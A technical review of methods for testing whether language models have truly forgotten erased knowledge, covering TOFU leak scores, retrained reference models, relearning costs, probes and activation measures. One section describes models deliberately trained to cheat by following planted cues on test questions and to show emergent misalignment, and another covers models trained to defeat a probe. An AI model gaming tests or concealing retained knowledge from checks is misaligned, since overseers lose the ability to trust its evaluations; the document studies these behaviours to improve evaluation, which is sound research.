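The table shows leak@k for a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens. A classifier gave each reply a 1 if it entailed the true answer and a 0 otherwise. The last column averages the same score over replies to questions about the authors the model should remember.

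| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| LoUK (another unlearning method) | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| Partial Model Collapse | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
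| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

RULE, the researchers' own method, starts from a model that has already gone through gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. In each of three rounds, it samples 20 replies per question and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. It also adds the model's own replies to the retain set.

Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better, which is correct if the goal is to prevent disclosure. Someone who asks each question 128 times would get the answer to about 4% of the questions from RULE's model and 89% from the original. A person whose private details could be exposed has little reason to care whether a correct reply came from memory or luck. Scholten and colleagues, who developed Partial Model Collapse, also aim to remove information from outputs. They point out that a model can infer unwanted information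 from other data even if it never trained on that information.

If the developer claims removal, however, the target is the retrained model's row. Both NPO versions score above it at every $k$, so they leak more than a model that never saw the data would. RULE and Partial Model Collapse score far below it. The retrained model gives the right answer in about 17% of its replies, and RULE's model does so in 0.1%, which suggests that training taught RULE's model to avoid right answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the scores can't prove it. The scores fit a model that still holds the answers and avoids them, which would be suppression, but they also fit one that has lost the answers and acquired a habit of refusing.

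A model could also score low because it can no longer respond properly on the subject. In Scholten and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model with three billion parameters typically ended up giving empty replies to forget-set questions, and an empty reply scores zero whatever the model knows. RULE's high score on the retain set makes general damage unlikely, but damage confined to the forgotten authors would not lower that score. RULE also trained on the test questions and used the same kind of entailment score to find leaks, so part of its advantage may come from replies that leak information without the classifier recognising it.

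The comparison needs more than one value of $k$. LoUK's score at $k=128$ is almost the same as the retrained model's, but at $k=1$ LoUK leaks less than a third as often.

### Guessable questions and lenient scores

A score of 0.169 is surprisingly high for facts about people who don't exist, so some of TOFU's questions must be easy to guess. If the retrained model had a 16.9% chance of answering each question correctly, its leak@8 would be 0.77. The measured value is 0.38, so its correct answers cluster on certain questions. One easily guessed answer is "She mainly writes in English", which *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* presents as a failure to forget. A model that had never read about the author might well guess English.

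Guessing also worked on real news articles. One article in Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples reported that bus route 666 to Hel in Poland had become route 669. A model retrained without the forget set answered 669 in at least one of 64 replies. The question mentioned the old number, which made 669 easier to guess, and related articles in the retain set could also have helped. Without the retrained model for comparison, an evaluator would take the same answer from an unlearned model as proof that unlearning had failed.

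Scoring can also create apparent leaks. A reply that gave one author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction scored 0.8 for shared wording, although it got the only important word wrong. The entailment classifier correctly gave it 0, but accepted a reply that placed another author in the leadership genre and mentioned personal and professional growth, even though the true answer also listed organisational effectiveness. The more partial answers a classifier accepts, the more often it will credit a model with knowledge the model lacks.

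The classifier can't be lenient throughout, because the original model scored only 0.288 on answers it had trained on. That is just 0.119 above the retrained model's single-reply score, which makes it hard to distinguish knowledge from guessing. Greedy decoding separated the two models better, with the original at 34.3% and the retrained model at 8.3%. It also made NPO's remaining knowledge easier to see. NPO leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding, more than twice the retrained model's rate, while under sampling NPO leaked on 20.5% and the retrained model on 16.8%. Sampling at temperature 1 adds mistakes when a model knows the answer and lucky guesses when it doesn't, so a comparison with a reference model should include both kinds of decoding.

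When an unlearned model reveals a fact it was meant to forget, its token probabilities may help show whether it remembered the fact or guessed it. After unlearning, one model twice revealed that a driving test in Northern Ireland cost £45.50. After the pound sign, it gave the 4 a probability of 0.18, then the 5 that followed 0.64 and the final 0 0.86. A model that was guessing should give the later digits lower probabilities, though some prices are more common than others, and two replies are very little evidence. The same measurement on a model retrained without the data would show how much of the confidence comes from ordinary patterns in prices.

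### Differences between retrained models

TOFU has its own test against a retrained model, called forget quality. It uses the truth ratio, which compares how likely a model finds wrong answers with how likely it finds a paraphrase of the right one. As *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) explains, forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which asks whether the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios could have come from the same distribution. With $n$ questions, and $D$ for the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, it is approximately

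$$2\exp(-n D^2)$$

A high value counts as good forgetting, but the same gap between the models can look acceptable or very poor depending on the number of questions. If $D$ is 0.2, forget quality is 0.40 for two forgotten authors with 40 questions between them, and about 0.0000002 for twenty authors with 400. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) reports that the measure was highly sensitive and often so low that it made clear comparison difficult.

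Broken models can pass this test. One sanity check in *TOFU* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, is that a network with random weights should get a high p-value on the forget set when compared with a retrained model. Neither model has learned to favor the right answers. The benchmark therefore reports a separate score for general usefulness, which should be low for the random network.

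Retraining also involves chance. Scholten and colleagues argue that comparing against one retrained model is not enough, because two training runs on the same data can produce models with substantially different properties. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) notes that some unlearning methods are deterministic, so repeating one on the same trained model gives the same result every time and makes the method look more reliable than it is. In *SUPREME* (2026), which tested image classifiers with ten random seeds, one method's accuracy on forgotten images differed from the retrained model's by 49 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 34.

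An evaluator should therefore train several reference models and check whether the unlearned model's score falls within their range. In the TOFU table, NPO scores 0.037 higher than the retrained model at $k=1$, which may or may not exceed the ordinary variation between retrained models. RULE's score of 0.001 would be much harder to explain by that variation.

The effect of unlearning also depends on the order of training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned the safety dataset in the same way each time. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with NPO, the average log-probability of standard refusals fell by 3.4 when the safety data had come third and by only 0.7 when it had come last. The order also affected whether the lost probability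 moved to paraphrases or to different ideas.

Yu and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for methods that use only the forget set, since these methods can't adjust for the training history without information about it. Their proof covers gradient ascent on linear regression, and their argument doesn't cover methods that also train on the retain set. The argument also concerns what an unlearning method can guarantee, so a developer who knows the original training order can still retrain in that order and use the result for comparison.

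### Erased answers that stand out

Some methods produce a Streisand effect in language models by making the true answer unnaturally improbable. Scholten and colleagues tested for this by turning 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They reworded the right answer so that it no longer matched the unlearned text, measured the probability the model assigned to each option, and picked the least likely one.

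If a model had no information about the authors, choosing the least likely option should succeed about a quarter of the time, or less often when the right answer happens to be the most plausible. With NPO, this strategy often succeeded on questions where the least likely option had a very low probability, so an attacker could often recover those answers. Partial Model Collapse showed no such pattern. The test used one small model, Phi-1.5, and a single training run, and an attacker would need the model's probabilities and a list of options that includes the right answer. Still, the result is better evidence of remaining information than a low leak@k score, because the model's probabilities single out the correct answer.

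An attacker can also learn which subjects a developer erased from a model. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU to see whether an attacker could distinguish a model's replies about erased material from its other replies. Models trained with RMU forgot the material thoroughly, but their replies about it were easy to identify. NPO passed this test but did badly on the retain set. NPO can pass this test and fail the one used by Scholten and colleagues, because this one examines generated replies and theirs examines the probabilities of given answers. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs many of the erased questions from NPO models even when the answers stay hidden.

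### Chance scores on hazardous knowledge

For WMDP, researchers have no retrained model for comparison, so they often use the 25% expected from guessing as the target. The NPO model scored a steady 26% on the biology questions, but it was avoiding the options or producing gibberish, so the score doesn't show that it had lost the knowledge. It chose the added "I don't know" option 94.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for RMU and 12.4% for the original model. When it wrote freely, it sometimes replaced the sensitive terms with rows of asterisks. The judge correctly found no leakage in these free replies, but that doesn't show what the model still knows.

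Chance may also be too low a target. *SHRED* (2026) found that at most 46.1% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions had a correct answer containing a keyword from the texts that models are supposed to forget. Even that figure overstates the overlap, because one match came from the word "special", which had unrelated meanings in the two places.

A model that never saw those texts would score about 38% if it guessed on the 46.1% and got half of the other questions right from general knowledge. If the unlearned model scored 25%, unlearning would then have damaged knowledge from elsewhere. A developer may want that if the aim is to eliminate a dangerous ability whatever its source. In that case, the right reference is a model trained without any of the text that teaches the ability, and there is much more of that text than the benchmark's forget set contains.

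### Matching the reference without removing anything

A model's outputs can match the reference while the system still contains all the knowledge it was meant to erase. Tiwary and colleagues' own method keeps the original model, with its weights unchanged, and uses it to draft every reply. Software compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to the draft. If the original's is much higher, the draft probably contains erased material, so the software rejects it and requests another with the rejected content words blocked. On TOFU, this brought measures of forgetting and leakage close to a retrained model's, although the method is designed only to suppress the knowledge.

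Cong and colleagues also leave the original model intact. They train two small assistant models, one on the forget set together with similar material from the retain set, and another on the similar material alone. At each token, they combine the raw scores:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{original}} - \beta^-\,\ell^- + \beta^+\,\ell^+$$

Here $\ell^-$ comes from the assistant that learned the forget set, $\ell^+$ comes from the other assistant, and $\beta^-$ and $\beta^+$ set the strength of each correction. The subtraction lowers the scores of answers that depend on the forget set, and the addition restores knowledge of nearby subjects that the model should keep. The method gave the best overall score in five of six main TOFU settings. Anyone with access to the system's files could switch off the correction and recover the original model.

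A company that serves a model through a chat window could use either method to keep a promise about what users will see. It could not use these methods to support a claim that it had deleted the information from the model, no matter how closely the outputs matched those of a retrained one.

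## Testing by further training and by reading internal activations

A model can match a reference model's outputs and still contain everything its developer wanted to erase, so evaluators with access to the weights use two further tests. They can train the model a little more and see how quickly the failure returns, or look for traces of the failure in its internal activations.

### The cost of relearning

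Relearning is further training that brings back an erased capability or behaviour. Its cost means little without a comparison, since a model that never had the capability can learn it too. Let $n_{\text{treated}}$ be the amount of training after which the treated model shows the failure at some chosen rate, and $n_{\text{ref}}$ the amount that a reference model needs on the same data. The useful figure is

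$$R = \frac{n_{\text{treated}}}{n_{\text{ref}}}$$

If $R$ is well below 1, the treated model had a head start, so part of what produces the failure probably survived. If the failure was removed, $R$ should be near 1. Suppose a failure returns after 40 training examples. This is strong evidence of suppression if the reference model needs 400 examples to learn the failure, but if the reference model also needs 40, the failure is just easy to learn.

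The evaluator also has to choose the training data. Any model can learn the failure from the original data, so the only informative result is how quickly the treated model learns it compared with a model that never had it. If the failure returns after training on unrelated data, it must come from something already in the model, because the data couldn't have introduced it. A return after training on related data gives weaker evidence than that, because related data may contain hints of the failure.

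Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made this comparison with image generators. They made some models forget the digit 1 and others forget male faces, then retrained each on 20 forgotten images. They did the same retraining on a reference model that had been trained only on the retain set. After equal training, most of the digit models had regained about 0.3 times as much of the forgotten class as the reference model, while the face models had regained 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. Four of the unlearning methods were the same in both experiments, so a method that passes this test on one dataset may fail it on another. Gradient ascent showed no recovery on the digits, but it had ruined the model's images. Each figure comes from a single run and 128 generated images.

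When a model is retrained on related data, the form of the sentences can matter more than their subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether retraining brought back their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, including their names, and another contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. The second set restored the forgotten names more strongly under all three unlearning methods tested. In one case the first set restored none, so an evaluator who retrained only on the same topic would have judged the forgetting durable.

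Yoon and colleagues also found that recovery can peak partway through retraining, and that an earlier benchmark had given its larger datasets more updates. They therefore trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the highest score reached. The reference model should be scored the same way, because taking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result for any model. Rewording the forget set into varied sentence forms before unlearning made the forgetting more durable.

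### Two deliberately misaligned models

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting a model and then retrained the corrected models. They use "suppression" for any reduction in a behaviour, regardless of what remains in the model.

The researchers first built two kinds of misaligned model. The first kind cheats on multiple-choice questions. They trained it on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. Of these questions, 80% included a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed it, and the example answers followed the cue. They built one version from GPT-OSS-20B and another from the smaller Qwen3-4B. The second kind is GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on insecure code, which shows emergent misalignment without needing a particular cue.

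The researchers could target the cheating directly with 1,000 cued questions and properly reasoned answers. The model trained on insecure code had no identifiable trigger, so they used general safety examples. The main methods were supervised fine-tuning on good answers, gradient ascent on the bad ones, and two forms of reinforcement learning. One of these, GRPO, samples several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

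The other is their own method, PEARL, which trains the model to recover from replies that have already started to go wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning offers little practice at this, because a model that mostly behaves well rarely starts a bad reply, which is also one of the causes that Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment. PEARL works as follows:

1. Collect bad replies from the misaligned model.
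2. Cut each one off at a random point.
3. Have the model in training continue from there several times, and also answer the plain prompt several times.
4. Score only the newly written text, and compare each score with others from the same starting point.

For a continuation with reward $r_i$, in a group with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the strength of the update depends on

$$A_i = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\,-c,\,c\right)$$

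where clipping limits the value to between $-c$ and $c$. Suppose one of four continuations recovers and earns 1, and the others carry on cheating and earn −1. Before clipping, the recovery gets a value of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the rare success has three times the weight of any one failure. If all four earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare and training discards the group.

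### Low cheating rates before retraining

He and colleagues measured cheating on 200 new questions. They took the questions that a model answers correctly without a cue and calculated the share on which it switches to the planted wrong option when the cue is present. The table gives this rate and the accuracy on cued questions.

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
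|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| Then supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Then gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Then GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| Then PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

Gradient ascent gave Qwen3-4B the lowest cheating rate in the table, 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of cued questions correctly. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would score around 10%. The model must usually have failed to give a usable answer when the cue appeared, though it still answered 39.5% of questions correctly without one. This is breakage, but it would have looked like the best result if judged by cheating rate alone. He and colleagues report that gradient ascent made replies incoherent, and that retraining on cheating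 examples restored the model's ability to answer but also increased cheating.

The original models already followed a planted cue fairly often, so a cheating rate near zero is lower than that of a model that never had the training. Few developers would object to this difference, but it means the corrected models lost a bad habit and also learned to resist cues.

### Retraining the corrected models

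The next table shows cheating by the corrected GPT-OSS-20B models after retraining on either the original data, which contained cheating examples, or unrelated data, which consisted of 6,000 reasoning problems.

| Correction method | Before retraining | 500 original examples | 2,000 original examples | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
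| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The first two methods began with cheating rates within about five percentage points of PEARL's but ended some 14 points higher after 2,000 examples. A low rate right after correction was therefore a poor predictor of how long the rate would stay low.

These figures may not show a fast return to cheating. Training on 2,000 examples raised the original model's cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%, so if the training settings were similar, all three corrected models were slower to start cheating than a model that had never been taught to. The rise after unrelated training is also ambiguous. It shows that a tendency to follow cues survived, but this may be the tendency the original model already had, which produced its 26.1% cheating rate.

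PEARL's effect did not always last longest. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both reached a cheating rate of about 7.5% after further training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the fine-tuned model cheated less. In their paper, He and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning data that addressed the cue directly. When developers know exactly what triggers a failure, plain examples of the right behaviour may be enough.

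PEARL had a much larger advantage on the model trained on insecure code. The same judge scored PEARL's replies during training and supplied the main results, so He and colleagues repeated the evaluation with other judges. The table shows the share of answers that one of these, Qwen3-30B, judged misaligned after retraining on insecure code. The two reinforcement learning methods in the table began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The first row, labeled "Base", starts near 1%, so it is presumably the original model before it saw any insecure code.

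| Model | No retraining | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 13.9% | 11.6% | 17.1% |
| GRPO | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 13.3% |
| PEARL | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

After 500 examples, the fine-tuned model was more misaligned than the base model, which suggests that it started closer to misalignment. But two other judges ranked the two models the other way, so this evidence is weak. By all three judges' scores, PEARL's model stayed below 1.5%, while the base model eventually reached about 30%.

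Most of this durability seems to come from the practice at recovering. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues gave GRPO as many sampled replies per prompt as PEARL, but without the bad openings. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the GRPO model gave misaligned answers 1.50% of the time, compared with 0.12% for the PEARL model. PEARL's bad openings came from the misaligned model it was correcting, so that model could practise only on failures it happened to produce. Training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back under any of the methods tested.

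### A secret that returned and one that did not

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, describe one of the fastest returns of a suppressed output. They trained a tiny network of about 810,000 parameters to recall a secret, then edited its weights until the network almost never produced it. A single training step on the secret brought it back. They conclude that the edit had not removed the secret.

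Other evidence in their paper supports that conclusion, but the speed of return doesn't establish it. The same test gave two steps for the unedited network, which already knew the secret, and three for some other edits. Differences of one or two steps are too small to interpret, and the researchers did not measure how fast a network that had never seen the secret would learn it. When they trained the edited network on background text instead, it gave the secret a probability below 0.3% throughout. An evaluator who used only that text would have concluded that the edit was durable.

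Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* a case in which private facts did not return after further training. Their method, Whiteout, fine-tunes a model on about ten examples that replace a person's real birthday, email or home address with a plausible false one. They protected five people at a time, then retrained the model on the true details of four until it answered correctly about all four. It never gave the fifth person's true details.

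The retraining data contained nothing about the fifth person, so the result shows only that restoring some facts did not restore another. This is some evidence that the method did not work through one general habit of withholding private facts, since undoing that habit for four people would probably have exposed the fifth. The result does not show how much training on the fifth person's own details the model would need to reveal them, or whether a reference model would need the same amount. The test drew 100 replies per fact, so it could have missed a leak rate of up to 3%.

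A membership test, which checks for signs that a model was trained on a text, adds better evidence. It detected the true facts before the overwriting and only the false ones afterwards. Ha and colleagues used 500 random false values as a baseline for facts the model never learned. The model's answers about protected people were also narrow. More than 80% of them matched the false value exactly, whereas a model that had never known a birthday would probably guess several dates.

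In the same study, gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training also hid the protected facts but did serious damage. After NPO, Gemma 3's accuracy on easy science questions fell from 86% to 3%, and it answered questions about birthdays with a repeating string of months. These methods were at a disadvantage because Ha and colleagues ran them without a retain set.

### Suppression during pretraining

With small models, researchers can create a reference model by filtering the data before pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch. They used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked documents, which made up 20% of the corpus.

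Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, trains on the filtered corpus and uses some of the removed text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which they call suppression. They then measured how much text from PubMed, a library of medical research, each finished model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for the largest model size.

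| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

A model that had repeatedly trained against medical text was about 20 times harder to teach than one that had seen far less of it. The ratio was 3.1 for the smallest models and rose with size. RMU, which Glarou and Jaggi applied after pretraining, added little. The comparison suggests that the timing of the intervention matters, though RMU and gradient ascent are also different methods.

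Three qualifications apply to the factor of 20. First, every model caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what DETER's model saw in pretraining. Second, some medical text will have got past the filtering classifier, so a model that had truly seen none might have needed more than 0.10 million tokens, which would make the ratio smaller. Third, 0.10 million tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is too little to teach a model medicine, so part of what the filtered model picked up was probably the style of medical papers. DETER's model still did worse than the filtered one on medical exam questions after much longer retraining, which partly answers this last concern.

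Glarou and Jaggi also found that retraining can quickly undo most of a heavy initial loss in performance. In one variant, the two kinds of training step shared the optimiser's running record of past updates. Before retraining, this variant's extra prediction loss on medical text was 10.99, compared with 0.47 for the standard version. Nearly all of the difference disappeared within a few steps of retraining, and both versions needed about the same amount of PubMed text to catch up. An evaluator who tested the models only before retraining would have thought that unlearning had been far more thorough in the variant.

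PEARL and DETER show that a failure can be absent and stay absent through a good deal of retraining. But the large amount of retraining needed to bring it back is not evidence of removal, because a model that had merely lost the failure would be as easy to teach as the reference model, and these models were harder to teach. Relearning at the same rate as the reference, a ratio of exactly 1, would also be inconclusive. Suppose a model keeps enough of a capability to relearn it ten times faster than the reference, but its safety training makes each example a tenth as effective. The two effects cancel, so the model matches the reference with most of the capability intact. Relearning faster than the reference is good evidence of suppression, but slower relearning only measures durability and doesn't show what remains in the model.

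For a developer who publishes a model's weights, durability may be the more useful property.

### Probes for memorised text

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal states to find out whether those states contain particular information. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for features such as sentence length or grammatical categories. After unlearning, a probe can test whether a model still represents a text it no longer recites.

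A probe trained on one memorised passage may learn only to recognise its words. Rupa and Andy avoid this by testing the probe on a passage it has not seen:

1. Choose several passages that the model can recite, such as the opening of a common software licence, and write a similar version of each that it can't recite.
2. Record the model's internal states at the end of each passage, after a range of neutral openings.
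3. Leave out one pair, and train the probe to separate memorised passages from reworded ones in the remaining pairs.
4. Test the probe on the pair left out, then repeat with each of the others.

A probe might succeed simply because the reworded versions sound different. Rupa and Andy therefore repeat the procedure with two sets of reworded passages, neither of them memorised, and subtract the second accuracy from the first:

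$$g = \text{accuracy}_{\text{memorised vs reworded}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{reworded vs reworded}}$$

Averaged over layers, $g$ ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 in three models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A network with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, still scored 0.19, while the trained version scored 0.32. Much of the average therefore does not reflect memorisation. The difference is clearer in the deeper layers, where the trained network's score peaked at 0.64 and the random network's fell to about zero.

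They then applied four published unlearning methods to the 70-million-parameter model. Gradient ascent made the memorised passages far less probable, but the probe's accuracy at the deepest layer stayed at 0.929. Accuracy was also 0.929 after NPO and "I don't know" training, and fell to 0.857 after RMU. These results are weak evidence because they rest on very few passages. With randomly shuffled labels, the best accuracy over several layers reached 0.929 in one trial out of twenty.

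An experiment with a reference model is more convincing. Rupa and Andy trained one tiny network to memorise nine secrets, and a second on the same prompts with continuations that kept changing, so it had nothing fixed to memorise. They then trained the first network to imitate the second's outputs. Afterwards, the first network gave the secrets almost no probability and predicted other text as well as before. The probe still separated the memorised prompts with 0.922 accuracy, compared with at most 0.661 in the second network. The two networks behaved alike, so comparing their outputs would have missed this internal difference.

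### Readable and usable information

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Rupa and Andy tested for this by deleting the direction their probe relied on from the model's internal states at one layer. The probe's advantage at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages, and each token's probability fell by at most about 11% on average. The signal the probe detected was therefore mostly separate from what produced the recitation, although later layers partly rebuilt the deleted signal.

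A successful probe after unlearning therefore shows that the model differs from one that never saw the text, but not that it could still recite the text. The surviving trace might be something like familiarity, without the words themselves. To show that the information is usable, researchers have to get the model to use it by altering prompts, changing its internal states or training it further. A readable trace that nobody can exploit may still matter to a developer who promised deletion, but much less to one who promised only to prevent disclosure.

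A probe's failure can also be misleading. When Rupa and Andy trained a model to defeat their probe, the probe's accuracy fell to 0%. The probe was choosing between two answers, so reversing its choices would give 100%, which means the information was still there with its sign flipped. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This correction lifts even a useless probe's score above 50%, so they also recommend comparing the corrected score with one from shuffled labels.

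Results may also differ between facts a model learned in pretraining and facts researchers added later. A probe trained on naturally memorised passages did no better than chance on a sentence that Rupa and Andy had inserted by fine-tuning. Many unlearning benchmarks, including TOFU, rely on inserted facts.

### Activation fragmentation

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for a model's knowledge of a subject without training a probe. They reason that if a model knows about a subject, questions about it should all push the model's internal states in a similar direction. If it knows nothing about the subject, the questions should push those states in scattered directions, which they call activation fragmentation.

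To isolate the push, they write an anonymised version of each question, with the identifying name replaced, and subtract its internal state from that of the original. For a question $q_i$ with $K$ anonymised versions $a_i^{(1)},\dots,a_i^{(K)}$, and $h$ for the average internal state at a chosen layer,

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h\big(a_i^{(k)}\big)$$

The subtraction cancels much of what comes from grammar and phrasing. They then divide the questions into ten batches, find the average direction $d_b$ in each, and compare all 45 pairs of batches:

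$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{45}\sum_{b<c}\cos^2(d_b, d_c)$$

$F$ is 0 when all the batches point along the same line and 1 when they are all at right angles to one another. The calculation doesn't require the model to write a reply, so a refusal can't interfere with it.

They first tested ten chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The known subject was Harry Potter (96 questions), and the unknown subject was TOFU's invented authors (100 questions). $F$ was higher for the invented authors in every model, by 0.69 on average. For this comparison, they picked the layer that separated the two subjects best, but a fixed layer about 80% of the way through the network also worked.

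The separation is impressive, but ignorance may not explain all of it. TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so 100 questions must involve at least five unconnected people, while the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world. Questions about unconnected people might scatter even in a model that knew them all. Asking a model the same TOFU questions before and after training it on the authors would control for this difference.

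Peleg and colleagues then tested whether fragmentation predicts how easily someone can recover unlearned knowledge. They applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to three models and three subjects, then tried several approaches to recovering the knowledge. For each approach, the table shows the rank correlation between recovery and one measure of scatter, over 44 or 45 unlearned models. The second and third approaches use entropy-based measures, and the second omits the anonymised comparison.

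| How the researchers tried to recover the knowledge | Correlation with scatter |
|---|---|
| Giving examples in the prompt | −0.51 |
| Searching automatically for a prompt | +0.45 |
| Altering internal states directly | +0.48 |
| Testing for membership in the training data | none that was significant |

Correlations of this size account for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. The change of sign is a bigger problem for an evaluator, because more scatter correlated with less recovery from examples in the prompt but with more recovery from the two approaches that search for a prompt or alter internal states. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a prompt with examples needs one coherent direction to work with, whereas the other approaches benefit from having many directions to exploit. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this explanation. Until someone does, a high score can't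 serve as a general sign that knowledge is hard to recover.

Differences between models may also drive part of the correlations. The automatic prompt search never succeeded against Llama-3 with any unlearning method, and examples in the prompt recovered very little from any model on average. The correlations reached −0.85 and −0.89 at single late layers, but these were the strongest results from a search over many layers and were based on 11 and 15 models.

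Fragmentation did reveal a similarity to the original model that the outputs did not. After gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, the model's replies shared no wording with the forgotten answers, but its fragmentation had hardly changed. RMU, which acts on internal states directly, changed fragmentation more. Peleg and colleagues suggest using the measure as a first check that takes little compute before running attacks. None of their recovery methods retrained the model, so it is still unknown whether fragmentation predicts how much training a model needs to relearn the answers.
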